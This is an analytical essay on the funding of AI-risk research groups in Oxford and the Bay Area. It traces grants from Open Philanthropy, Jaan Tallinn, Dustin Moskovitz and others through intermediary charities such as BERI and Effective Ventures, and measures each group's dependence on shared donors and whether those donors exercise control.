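Effective Ventures and CFAR had to settle with FTX's estate over money they had accepted partly for other people's projects. Grants to Oxford often pass through an intermediary charity too. Up to and including the main 2026 round, donors in the Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded about $4.0 million, excluding matching pledges, to five research groups in Oxford: FHI, the Oxford Martin initiative, the Oxford China Policy Lab, Nick Bostrom's Macrostrategy Research Initiative and Forethought. BERI, in Berkeley, was the receiving charity for $3.1 million of this. Including pledges, BERI's share is $3.6 million of $4.5 million.

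The wide count gives much the same result. The fund's donors granted $6.6 million to the Oxford side, and about 78% of it went first to charities that, judging by their names, are American. This is despite nearly three-quarters of the money coming originally from Tallinn, who lives in Europe.

### Why donors use a second charity

American donors can generally deduct gifts to American charities from their taxable income, but not gifts made directly to foreign ones, so many foreign universities have an American charity that accepts donations for them. An American foundation can pay a foreign charity, but it must either establish that the recipient is equivalent to an American public charity or supervise how it spends the money. One 2023 entry in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list has "Equivalency Determination" after the receiving charity's name.

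Tallinn and Open Philanthropy have both paid BERI to help CHAI. BERI and CHAI are in the same city, so giving through BERI avoids only the university's administration. Tax doesn't explain these payments, and it probably doesn't explain why Tallinn uses BERI, since he lives in Estonia and has little obvious use for an American deduction.

In a grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI (2017) argued for bypassing university administration. It said a small charity can make funding decisions quickly and try out several contractors, typically for two months, before committing to one. When CHAI arranged its first conference at short notice and outside office hours, Berkeley's staff were unavailable, so BERI hired an event coordinator. It also found a web developer to take over CHAI's website from a student. BERI was asking for up to $649,700, so it had a strong incentive to stress how slow universities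 are, but it also quoted a Berkeley administrator who agreed.

In January 2022 BERI surveyed 58 of its users and got 28 replies. Respondents reported that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have gone more slowly or taken more effort. They had received free help, most of them recently, so the figures probably overstate BERI's effect. The growth in demand is better evidence. BERI had 14 university collaborations at the time of the survey and reported working with 37 university groups when it published its goals for 2024.

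Oxford's rules were a particular problem for FHI. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), a history by one of its longest-serving researchers, describes a small grant that took 308 emails to get into FHI's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. In 2020 the philosophy faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. Every later grant to FHI in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list is listed with BERI as the receiving charity.

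### To Oxford through Berkeley

In early 2021, for example, Tallinn gave $478,000 from Estonia to BERI in Berkeley for the "BERI-FHI Collaboration", on the fund's recommendation. BERI could then hire people and buy things for FHI's researchers in Oxford, so much of the money probably never entered FHI's account at the university. Estimating FHI's dependence on Tallinn from Oxford's accounts would miss that part. The fund lists the grant as general support and does not divide it between staff time, equipment and travel.

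Half of the money that BERI accepted for Oxford was Tallinn's.

| Donor | To FHI through BERI | To the China lab through BERI |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $731,000 | $859,000 |
| Dustin Moskovitz | – | $1,246,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | – | $252,000 |
| Jed McCaleb | $34,000 | – |
| **Total** | **$765,000** | **$2,357,000** |

Tallinn's $1,590,000 went from Europe to California and back, so it adds nothing to the net transatlantic flow. The other $1,532,000 went from American donors to Europe.

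The EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* reports that by July 2022 BERI had received over $7 million from Tallinn, over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and over $1.6 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These sums include money for the groups BERI helps. The money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund is also largely Tallinn's, so adding it to the $7 million could count some grants twice.

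Lightcone has also accepted money for an Oxford group. In 2024 it received Tallinn's $170,000 grant for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, which was already a British company. Tallinn's $60,000 grant the next year went directly to the company. Lightcone accepts grants for several independent researchers too. In 2025, excluding pledges, it received about $1.2 million for other people's projects, nearly twice the $661,000 it received for its own work.

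### To Oxford through Americans for Oxford and Effective Ventures

Open Philanthropy's first grant to GPI, in 2018, went through Americans for Oxford, an American charity that raises money for the university. The grant, totaling $3,112,969, was to cover three research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visitors and seminars. Open Philanthropy says this total includes a supplement from August 2019, so the database lists two funding decisions as one entry.

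Open Philanthropy used a different route for later grants.

| Route to GPI | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Oxford | 2018 | $3,112,969 |
| University of Oxford | 2020 and 2021 | $6,632,712 |
| No intermediary named | 2022 | $2,296,001 |
| Effective Ventures | February 2023 | $2,506,291 |
| Effective Ventures and the university | October 2023 | $3,078,461 |
| **Total** | | **$17,626,434** |

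Open Philanthropy paid the university directly in 2020 and 2021, so it evidently didn't need an American charity to fund GPI and used Americans for Oxford for convenience.

Effective Ventures seems to have served another purpose, paying for things that the university was slow to buy or administer. The grants that went only through Effective Ventures were for running costs, including GPI's in February 2023 and the $400,000 that Open Philanthropy gave FHI in November 2021 for administration and operations. Effective Ventures also received the £1.5 million for FHI's office. Open Philanthropy sent its 2021 grant for FHI's early-career researchers through the university, which suggests that money for researchers usually went that way. The $400,000 went to the British charity, not its American counterpart, so tax was not the reason for using Effective Ventures.

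A grant filed under the university's name may also have gone partly to another organization. Longterm Wiki's *University of Oxford — New Office for Effective Altruism Organizations* lists $776,271 for an office that CEA would share with FHI, GPI and the Forethought Foundation. The sum covered two grants, one to the university and one to CEA.

### From Oxford to California through the Long-Term Future Fund

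Money has also gone from an Oxford charity to California, mostly through the Long-Term Future Fund, one of CEA's four EA Funds. Donors pay into the fund, and a small committee decides which people and organizations working on risks to humanity's future get the money.

The fund paid out $4,236,804 between March 2017 and November 2020.

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| MIRI | $678,994 |
| CFAR | $324,021 |
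| CHAI | $75,000 |
| BERI | $14,838 |
| **The older Bay Area organizations** | **$1,092,853** |
| AI Impacts and Ought | $135,000 |
| Everyone else | $3,008,951 |
| **Total** | **$4,236,804** |

About a quarter of the money went to the older Bay Area organizations, and 61% of their share came in a single round in July 2018, when MIRI received $488,994 and CFAR $174,021.

Individuals and small projects, such as summer schools, received roughly $2.3 million. The payout records list these recipients but often omit where they lived. Some were certainly in the Bay Area, including Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley who received $55,000 in 2020. Others were elsewhere, including Lucius Caviola, who received $50,000 for research at Harvard (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Even if half of the $2.3 million went to people in the Bay Area, the fund would have sent only about $2.2 million to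 them and the older organizations combined.

The fund grew considerably after 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports that the fund made 27 grants worth $1,650,795 over the following months and expected up to $220,000 of this to be returned. *Long-Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reports another $2,081,577 for 34 recipients. The average grant in both reports was about $61,000, which suggests that the fund was still giving mainly to individuals and small projects. Its totals exclude four grants worth $230,000 that it referred to private donors.

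Some of the later grants cannot be traced. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* that over eleven months, 25 recipients of grants totaling $790,251 asked the fund to withhold their names, and 13 recipients of grants totaling $529,819 asked it to leave their grants out of its public reports. The $1.1 million for the older Bay Area organizations is therefore a minimum for the fund's whole history.

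### Whose money was it?

The donors are a better guide to the source of these grants to California than CEA's British origins. Tallinn is the largest donor that public records identify with certainty. He gave the fund $675,000 in the first half of 2021, $1,417,000 in the second half and $692,000 in late 2023, a total of $2,784,000.

Tallinn's grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund can't have paid for the $1.1 million, because the Long-Term Future Fund had paid out all of it by November 2020, before it received his first grant by that route. The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report described its application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a way to fill a gap. It expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020. Before Tallinn's grant, it had relied on other donors, and the payout records don't show which countries they lived in.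 Some were probably British, but there is no good basis for calling the whole $1.1 million British money.

The source of the money is clearer from 2021. Tallinn's two grants that year equal 56% of the $3.7 million in the two 2021 reports, though any other payouts in 2021 would lower that share. If his money then went to someone in Berkeley, it crossed the Atlantic from Estonia, not Britain.

Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's later money probably came from the United States. Open Philanthropy gave EA Funds $7,783,000 for regranting in February 2022, and the fund may have received part of it. Any of that money that reached Berkeley originally came from San Francisco. FTX gave the fund about $750,000, which Effective Ventures later repaid.

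Some of this money may never have been in Britain. Tallinn's last grant to the fund went to Effective Ventures' American charity. His $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a separate regranting fund, also went to an American charity in 2024.

The Long-Term Future Fund was legally part of a charity from Oxford, but people in California made some of its grant decisions. Adam Gleave, a doctoral student at CHAI, was one of two managers who joined in 2020, according to the fund's *September 2020* (2020). By the end of 2021, the committee also included Oliver Habryka of Lightcone.

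CEA's other funds add almost nothing to the Californian total. The EA Infrastructure Fund gave $5,000 to a community center in Berkeley in 2018. The known grants from Oxford charities to the older Bay Area organizations total about 2% of what Open Philanthropy gave the same organizations.

### An office in Harvard Square

A recipient's name can also be misleading when an American donor pays for work in America. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded CEA $8,875,000 over five years to lease and refurbish an office in Harvard Square, Massachusetts. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard Square Coworking Space* (2022) describes it as a coworking space for about 50 people, managed by CEA. Because CEA began in Oxford, someone could mistake this for a large grant to Oxford.

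In April 2023 Open Philanthropy made a second grant for the office, giving $7,644,020 to Effective Ventures' American charity. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism Harvard Square Coworking Space 2023* (2023) explains that the same charity had received the first grant under an earlier name. So the $8,875,000 went from California to an American charity and then paid for an office in Massachusetts, without needing to pass through Oxford.

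Open Philanthropy's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA — Harvard Square Coworking Space* (2023) has the same amount and month as the second grant, and the descriptions are nearly identical. It is almost certainly a duplicate, so the two grants total $16.5 million, not $24.2 million.

Open Philanthropy also listed two smaller Massachusetts offices under CEA's name, giving $5,318,000 for a biosecurity workspace in Boston and $250,000 for an AI safety group's office at Harvard. Including the Harvard Square office, its grants for these offices total $22.1 million, more than all of its awards to FHI.

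### CEA's general support

Removing the Massachusetts offices still leaves a very large sum for CEA. Open Philanthropy listed 22 grants under its name.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| General support, including some community-building grants | $86,200,528 |
| Offices in Massachusetts | $14,443,000 |
| Discretionary and regranting funds | $5,500,000 |
| Other projects | $1,652,791 |
| **Total** | **$107,796,319** |

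Counting the general support and other projects in this table brings the wide totals for Oxford and the Bay Area about level. Oxford's earlier minimum of $76.1 million from Open Philanthropy, without Wytham Abbey, includes at most $2.9 million of the money in the table. Adding the rest of the general support and other projects raises it to roughly $161 million, compared with about $156 million for the Bay Area, including the four newer groups around Berkeley. California's apparent lead at the end of 2021 probably disappears as well, since CEA had received $21.3 million in general support by then.

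That comparison depends on treating CEA as an Oxford organization wherever its staff worked. Its conferences and student groups were in many countries, and Open Philanthropy labeled about $5 million of the grants as going to the American charity. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism General Support EVF USA* lists another $3,543,240 for the American charity, which is not in the table, and a simultaneous grant to the British one. The narrow count avoids this problem by leaving CEA out.

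### Counting each dollar once

Under the rule against double counting, each sum counts toward the organization that finally spends it. But money that BERI spends on FHI's behalf should count as FHI's, because it pays for FHI's work.

We count payouts from pooled funds, but not gifts into them, because individual gifts can't be matched to individual grants. We exclude a payout from the transatlantic totals unless the records show where the fund's donors were.

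| Grant | Receiving charity | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, $478,000 in 2021 | BERI | Estonia to FHI, no crossing |
| Tallinn, $170,000 in 2024 | Lightcone | Estonia to Bostrom's group, no crossing |
| Moskovitz, $1,246,000 in 2026 | BERI | California to the China lab, eastward |
| Open Philanthropy, $3,112,969 in 2018 | Americans for Oxford | California to GPI, eastward |
| Open Philanthropy, $400,000 in 2021 | Effective Ventures, Britain | California to FHI, eastward |
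| Open Philanthropy, $8,875,000 in 2022 | Effective Ventures, America | California to Massachusetts, neither side |
| Tallinn, $2,784,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund | CEA, later Effective Ventures | Left out, since the fund's payouts count instead |
| Long-Term Future Fund, $678,994 to MIRI | – | Income for MIRI, direction unknown |

A grantee's dependence on each donor can be estimated by dividing a fund's payouts in proportion to what each donor gave. If Tallinn supplied 56% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2021, a $50,000 grant that year would include about $28,000 of his. By the same method, none of MIRI's $678,994 would count as his, unless he also gave to the fund before 2021 by some other route.

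## Adding up the flows and measuring dependence on shared donors

The donors counted so far gave a total of $51.6 million to the Bay Area's research groups and $46.6 million to Oxford's. By the wide count, Oxford received about twice as much as the Bay Area, $167.7 million compared with $81.8 million. These totals leave out Wytham Abbey and the newer groups around Berkeley.

Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The grant records behind the earlier totals don't include this gift, and without it Oxford would lead the Bay Area by $5 million in the narrow count. According to the same announcement, MIRI also raised enough from other people to earn all of Tallinn's $1,607,000 matching pledge, so the pledge now counts as a grant. With it included, the Bay Area received more than Oxford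 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, even if Oxford's groups collected all of their own pledges.

One could reasonably leave the $10 million out of the narrow count. MIRI (2025) says its main focus was technical research until about 2022 and has been public communication and policy since then. Research makes up about $2.3 million of its projected $8 million budget for 2026, and much of that research is on policy.

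Amounts in the grid are in millions of dollars. The first column combines Open Philanthropy's grants with Moskovitz's personal gifts, and "other donors" are those who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

| Recipient | Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz | Tallinn | Other donors | FTX, after repayments | Long-Term Future Fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 21.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | – | 22.3 |
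| GPI | 17.6 | – | – | – | – | 17.6 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | 5.4 | 0.3 | – | – | – | 5.7 |
| Other university AI projects | 0.9 | – | – | – | – | 0.9 |
| **Oxford, narrow count** | **45.3** | **1.1** | **0.3** | **0.0** | **–** | **46.6** |
| CEA, related charities and offices | 102.7 | 0.5 | – | – | – | 103.3 |
| GovAI after it left FHI | 8.8 | 1.3 | – | – | – | 10.1 |
| 80,000 Hours | 4.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | – | – | 5.0 |
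| Independent research groups | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | – | – | 2.7 |
| **Oxford, wide count** | **162.3** | **4.8** | **0.5** | **0.0** | **–** | **167.7** |
| MIRI | 24.8 | 2.5 | 0.0 | – | 0.7 | 28.0 |
| CHAI | 20.6 | 2.7 | 0.3 | – | 0.1 | 23.6 |
| **Bay Area, narrow count** | **45.3** | **5.2** | **0.3** | **–** | **0.8** | **51.6** |
| Lightcone | 10.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | – | 21.8 |
| CFAR | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | – | 0.3 | 6.1 |
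| BERI | 1.7 | 0.7 | – | – | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| **Bay Area, wide count** | **61.1** | **16.5** | **0.8** | **2.2** | **1.1** | **81.8** |

Most of Oxford's wide total is CEA's. Without CEA, Oxford falls to $64.4 million, behind the Bay Area. Adding Redwood Research, FAR.AI, MATS and the Alignment Research Center to the Bay Area's total would also put it ahead, at about $206 million, even if Oxford's total included Wytham Abbey. A claim that one side received more is therefore of little use unless it lists the groups counted.

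### How much crossed the Atlantic

The direction of the flow is much more certain. The table gives three ways of locating the same grants, again in millions of dollars.

| Grant runs from and to | East, narrow | West, narrow | Net east, narrow | East, wide | West, wide | Net east, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's home to place of work | 45.3 | 5.2 | 40.1 | 162.6 | 16.5 | 146.1 |
| Donor's home to receiving charity | 41.7 | 6.0 | 35.7 | 152.5 | 20.1 | 132.4 |
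| Grantmaker's address to place of work | 46.6 | 0.8 | 45.8 | 167.7 | 1.1 | 166.6 |

The first row follows the counting rules and is the best estimate. In the second row, Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to GPI counts as staying in the United States because an American charity received it. Tallinn's money for FHI appears to go west because BERI received it. The wide figures in the second row are approximate because Open Philanthropy did not always name the receiving charity.

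The third row counts the Survival and Flourishing Fund as Californian and the Long-Term Future Fund as British. This changes the totals most, because Tallinn's $16.5 million for the Bay Area drops out of the westward flow and his grants to Oxford become American money. Even so, under all three methods at least seven dollars go east for every dollar that goes west.

Nearly all the money that went from the Bay Area to Oxford came from Bay Area donors rather than the area's AI risk organizations. BERI and Lightcone passed about $3.7 million to Oxford groups, but Tallinn, Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy and others had given them the money for that purpose. These records contain no grant to an Oxford group that MIRI, CHAI, CFAR, Lightcone or BERI paid for out of its own funds. The same donors financed both Berkeley's organizations and Oxford's institutes.

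### From totals to dependence

The totals are a poor measure of a donor's power because they leave out the recipient's other income. Open Philanthropy's grants to GPI ($17.6 million) and to MIRI ($14.8 million, excluding Moskovitz's personal gift) are of similar size. But MIRI had about $43 million in other income between 2016 and 2024, while GPI had no other large donor in these records. If Open Philanthropy had stopped its grants, GPI would have had far less other income to rely on than MIRI.

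Dependence on shared donors is their contribution divided by all of the recipient's income over the same years.

A shared donor is one that funds at least one Oxford institute and at least one Bay Area organization. Shared donors include Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz, Tallinn, and smaller donors such as Jed McCaleb.

| Recipient | Period | Dependence on shared donors |
|---|---|---|
| FHI | 2005–2024 | 69% of known funding |
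| GPI | 2018–2025 | Probably more than half |
| MIRI | 2016–2020 | 49% |
| MIRI | 2016–2024 | 29% |
| MIRI | Fundraiser of December 2025 and gifts of early 2026 | 71% |
| Lightcone | 2025 | 11–21% of donations |
| Lightcone | 2026 | About two-thirds of known donations |

### MIRI and its cryptocurrency donors

MIRI has the best records of the four because it files a Form 990, the annual tax return required of most American charities. The filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show total income of $57.5 million from 2016 to 2024. Shared donors gave about $16.9 million of it. Most of that came from Open Philanthropy and about $2.0 million from Tallinn, including $1.1 million that he appears to have given through BERI before the Survival and Flourishing Fund existed. The rest came from McCaleb and from Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

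MIRI's *Top Contributors* is a useful check on these amounts. In October 2025 it listed Open Philanthropy's lifetime total as $14,758,050, within $2,000 of the sum of the grants. The April 2026 version is less suitable because it appears to include gifts to AI Impacts, for which MIRI accepts grants. Tallinn's total rose by $546,000 and the Future of Life Institute's by $162,000, exactly the sums they gave to AI Impacts in 2022 and 2023. If MIRI's tax filings also include money for AI Impacts, adding it to the shared donors' total raises their share from 29% to about 32%.

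Most of the remaining income came from people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists its largest contributors, apparently in order of size. The first is an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum who gave in 2018 and 2021, the second is Open Philanthropy, and the third is Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who gave $5.4 million. In 2021, MIRI received $25.8 million in contributions, more than in the previous four years combined.

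The anonymous donor is the largest source of uncertainty in the 29% figure. If that person has also given to an Oxford institute, he or she counts as a shared donor, and MIRI's dependence for 2016–2024 rises to at least 55%.

Small donors once mattered more. Soares (2015), in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, reported that 263 people gave $631,957, or 38% of MIRI's income that year. The investor Peter Thiel's foundation, another early supporter, gave $1.6 million in all.

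### Spreading a grant over its term

Single-year figures can be badly wrong if they ignore how long a grant was meant to last. Open Philanthropy's February 2020 grant of $7,703,750 to MIRI covered two years. Dividing the whole grant by MIRI's 2020 income gives 98%, which cannot be right because MIRI's contributions from all donors that year totaled $7,629,217, less than the grant. MIRI's accounts must have recorded part of the money in another year.

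Split evenly between 2020 and 2021, the grant was worth $3.85 million a year. That was 49% of MIRI's income in 2020, or 66% including half of Open Philanthropy's two-year 2019 grant (about $1.33 million). In 2021 it was only 15%, because the cryptocurrency gifts raised MIRI's income.

Those gifts distort the figures for the following years in the other direction. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) shows that it received $595,907 in contributions in 2024 and spent $6,508,701. Tallinn's $54,000 was the only grant from a shared donor that year in these records, so dependence was under 4% of income. But MIRI was spending mostly money it had received by 2021, when shared donors had given much more. Its net assets fell from $29.6 million at the end of 2021 to $15.2 million at the end of 2024. The figure for 2016–2024 better describes who paid for its work.

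### FHI and GPI

FHI was part of a university and filed no such returns, so its income has to be pieced together. Sandberg gives amounts for most of its large funders, and the grant records supply the rest. The shares below are calculated at $1.50 to the pound and $1.10 to the euro.

| Funder of FHI | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $21.3 million | 65% |
| Oxford Martin School | £2.5 million | 12% |
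| European Research Council | €2 million | 7% |
| Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million | 6% |
| Amlin, an insurance company | £0.9 million | 4% |
| Private individuals before 2016 | £0.76 million | 3% |
| Donors through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.0 million | 3% |

FHI's dependence on shared donors is 69%, counting Open Philanthropy and the fund's donors. The Future of Life Institute's money came from a 2015 grant program to which Elon Musk gave $10 million and Open Philanthropy $1.2 million. The institute also gave MIRI a grant, so on a strict reading it is a shared donor too, which raises FHI's dependence to 74%.

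Both figures are probably too high. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, also supported FHI, as Open Philanthropy noted in 2017, and the European Union paid for an early project on human enhancement. The table omits both because the amounts were not available. FHI also left a large part of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant unspent because the philosophy faculty limited hiring. If half of it went unspent, shared donors provided 61% of the money FHI could use.

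FHI's dependence on shared donors rose sharply from 2017, which the average for its whole life doesn't show. Before 2017, Open Philanthropy had given it only $115,652. If FHI's other income stayed at about £1 million a year from 2017 to 2021, shared donors supplied roughly 77% of its funding in that period.

FHI also had a small British charity attached to it. According to the Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation*, the charity took in about £270,000 in the period to March 2022 and spent about £73,000, too little to change the result. Its five trustees included Tallinn, Nick Beckstead and MIRI's Malo Bourgon.

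The EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* puts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's contribution to FHI at nearly $250,000, apparently leaving out the $765,000 that went through BERI.

For GPI, only a rough limit is possible. Open Philanthropy gave it $17.6 million, or more than $2 million a year over the institute's life. Other funders would have had to give another $17.6 million to bring Open Philanthropy's share down to half. No other donor in these records gave to GPI, so its dependence on shared donors was its dependence on Open Philanthropy. GPI was probably more dependent on shared donors than MIRI, and possibly more than FHI.

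### Lightcone's income and its debt

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund once provided most of Lightcone's funding, and FTX joined them in 2022, according to the forum discussion *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*. Open Philanthropy then cut back. Its last award, in October 2023, was $2,960,000 over two years, and its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* describes $370,000 of that as an "exit grant".

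By 2025 most of Lightcone's donations came from private individuals. It received about $3.1 million in gifts that year, and its conference venue in Berkeley earned another $3.2 million. Tallinn's ordinary grant of $661,000 was 21% of the gifts. His share may be only 11%, because he had planned to withhold half of later grants to recover part of what he paid toward the FTX settlement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists his matching pledge to Lightcone at $650,000, but Lightcone expected to collect no more than $325,000, which suggests that he did withhold half.

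The share rose again in 2026, when Moskovitz gave Lightcone $3,011,000 through the fund. Tallinn gave $178,000, and Lightcone Infrastructure's public appeal, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, had raised $1,457,155 of its $2 million goal. Shared donors supplied about two-thirds of known donations, or roughly 40% of income if the venue earned as much as in 2025.

The dependence measure leaves out debt, which is a serious omission for Lightcone. Tallinn would matter a great deal to Lightcone even if he never made it another grant, because he lent it about $16 million to buy the venue. Interest on the mortgage costs about $1 million a year, more than his ordinary grant for 2025.

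### Concentration

Two organizations can depend equally on shared donors and still be in different positions, because one has a single large donor and the other has ten. The sum of squared shares measures this. Each donor's share of income is squared and the results are added:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first donor's share, s₂ the second's, and so on. The result is 1 for a single donor and 0.1 for ten equal donors. Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration.

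MIRI's fundraiser of December 2025 and the two large gifts that followed make a convenient example.

| Donor | Amount | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10,000,000 | 61% | 0.376 |
| Anonymous donor | $2,900,000 | 18% | 0.032 |
| Jaan Tallinn, matching pledge | $1,607,000 | 10% | 0.010 |
| About 350 individual donors | $1,802,437 | 11% | Almost 0 |
| **Total** | **$16,309,437** | **100%** | **0.42** |

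A concentration of 0.42 is what about 2.4 donors giving equal amounts would produce, although more than 350 people gave. MIRI's figure for 2016–2024 was about 0.14, or about seven equal donors, if the anonymous investor who donated in 2018 and 2021 gave about as much as Open Philanthropy.

FHI's known funding gives 0.45, nearly all of it due to Open Philanthropy's share. But FHI had depended heavily on one funder before. Sandberg estimates that the Oxford Martin School supplied 60% of its money between 2005 and 2016 and Amlin 20%, which gives at least 0.40. Open Philanthropy replaced a main funder inside the university with one in San Francisco that also funded MIRI and CHAI, but its arrival did not make FHI's funding much more concentrated.

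### Donors new in 2025 and 2026

Of the roughly 350 people who gave to MIRI in December 2025, 195 had never given before, and they supplied 38% of the $1.8 million. More than two-thirds of the money arrived on or after December 25, as supporters tried to secure Tallinn's match before the deadline. The timing suggests that the pledge helped bring in outside money, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund had hoped, although many people give at the end of the year anyway. The anonymous gift of $2.9 million seems to have come from another Ethereum investor who was new to MIRI.

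Shared donors supplied 71% of these gifts. Without Moskovitz, they would have supplied 25%, a little below MIRI's earlier average. He had not been named as a MIRI donor before, but his fortune had already funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants to it. His $10 million would cover about fifteen months of MIRI's projected spending.

Dependence shows no sign of falling in Oxford either. The Oxford Martin initiative gained Tallinn as a donor in 2025, but he gave $311,000, while Open Philanthropy's award is worth about $1.36 million a year. Both donors also fund Berkeley. Moskovitz supplied 89% of the Oxford China Policy Lab's unconditional money in the 2026 round, and Tallinn gave the rest.

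Other donors now also give through Open Philanthropy, so the share of its grants that comes from Moskovitz and Tuna may be falling. This makes less difference to an Oxford institute than a new donor of its own would, because the institute still has to apply to the same grantmaker.

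## Testing for control in how grants were decided

How donors decided on grants is better evidence of control than how much they gave, because it shows what powers they had and which they used. Open Philanthropy supplied about two-thirds of FHI's known funding, but that share does not show whether Open Philanthropy had any say over FHI's research or choice of director.

### From dependence to control

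The best-known theory of how funding turns into power comes from the management book *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978), which explains what organizations do by looking at the outsiders whose resources they need. Its case studies were of Israeli managers and American defense contractors. According to AcaWiki's summary, Pfeffer and Salancik thought dependence was greater when the resource was important, when a few suppliers controlled it and when those suppliers could choose how to allocate it.

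Pfeffer and Salancik also made the stronger claim that dependence makes outside control "both possible and almost inevitable", in a passage quoted by the bookseller Schweitzer Online. The disagreement about Oxford and the Bay Area is over whether such control is almost inevitable, since few people would dispute that it is possible.

Organizations can respond to a powerful supplier by complying with its demands, avoiding them, or avoiding dependence on it, according to the lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing*. MIRI became less dependent on Open Philanthropy when cryptocurrency investors gave it large sums. In *More than a Metaphor*, Wry (2013) found broad support for resource dependence theory but thought researchers had neglected its most distinctive idea, that an organization must deal with many others whose agendas differ. FHI had to satisfy Oxford University as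 well as its donors. When Open Philanthropy gave FHI money to hire people, the university's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring them. In that dispute, the faculty had more control over FHI than its largest donor did.

Control means deciding what a recipient does, or who runs it, against its wishes. Four tests help to separate it from influence.

| Test | Evidence of control | Evidence of influence at most |
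|---|---|---|
| Leaders | The donor can appoint or remove the head | The donor knows and trusts the head |
| Work | The donor can order or veto a project | The donor pays for a project the recipient wanted |
| Conditions | The recipient must obey the donor to keep its money | The grant is for a purpose the recipient could have declined |
| Withdrawal | The recipient cannot replace the money and gives way | The recipient has reserves or other donors |

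If a donor could veto projects but never has, that is only weak evidence that the recipient is independent, since a recipient that expects a veto may never propose the project. The case for independence is much stronger if the donor never had that power.

### Common funding and common direction

Critics of the shared funding can draw their best argument from Pfeffer and Salancik's theory, because it does not require a donor who gives orders. Most of the large grants lasted one to five years, so the head of an institute always had a renewal to think about and a reason to avoid work the donor might dislike. If one donor pays for institutes in both Oxford and Berkeley, people in both places may make the same guesses about what the donor wants, and their research will become more alike without any instruction.

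Donors can also produce agreement by choosing grantees who already agree with them. A donor that funds only such grantees has little need to control them. In its 2016 assessment of MIRI, Open Philanthropy counted it in MIRI's favor that the group seemed "particularly well-aligned with our values".

A second donor is less of a safeguard if it cooperates with the first. AcaWiki describes an example from Pfeffer and Salancik's book in which two buyers and a supplier are likely to coordinate to reduce uncertainty. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz began choosing grants through the same process in 2026, so a group that disappoints one of them may now find it harder to get funding from the other.

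The main reply is that general support leaves the choices to the recipient. Every grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round is labeled general support, though many support one project within a larger organization. Open Philanthropy's grants varied much more.

| Recipient | Open Philanthropy's awards | Share labeled general support |
|---|---|---|
| GPI | $17.6 million | 100% |
| MIRI | $14.8 million | 99% |
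| FHI | $20.4 million | 10% |

The reply therefore works well for GPI and MIRI but poorly for FHI, whose money was mostly for particular programs and posts. GPI's first grant did come with a list of uses, but Open Philanthropy presented these as GPI's own plans.

A donor can fund a particular program without having told the grantee to run it. According to Open Philanthropy, FHI used part of its general support from 2017 for its AI governance program, and the July 2018 award then funded that program specifically. The donor seems to have followed a choice the institute had already made. Part of the 2018 award was conditional on hiring, but Open Philanthropy's description mentions no right to approve the people FHI chose, including Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the training program.

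These descriptions are limited as evidence because recipients reviewed them before publication, and neither side is likely to have let a dispute over terms appear in them.

General support also does not guarantee the next grant, so a cautious director could spend unrestricted money exactly as the donor would have wanted. GPI produced papers against the case for work on existential risk, which suggests that it was not so cautious.

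### Paying for research the donor doubted

Open Philanthropy made a grant to MIRI in 2016 despite disliking its main research, after an unusually thorough review. MIRI submitted five recent results, favoring work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what further hires might achieve. Technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part in the review. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and one of its program officers, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

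The advisers compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for.

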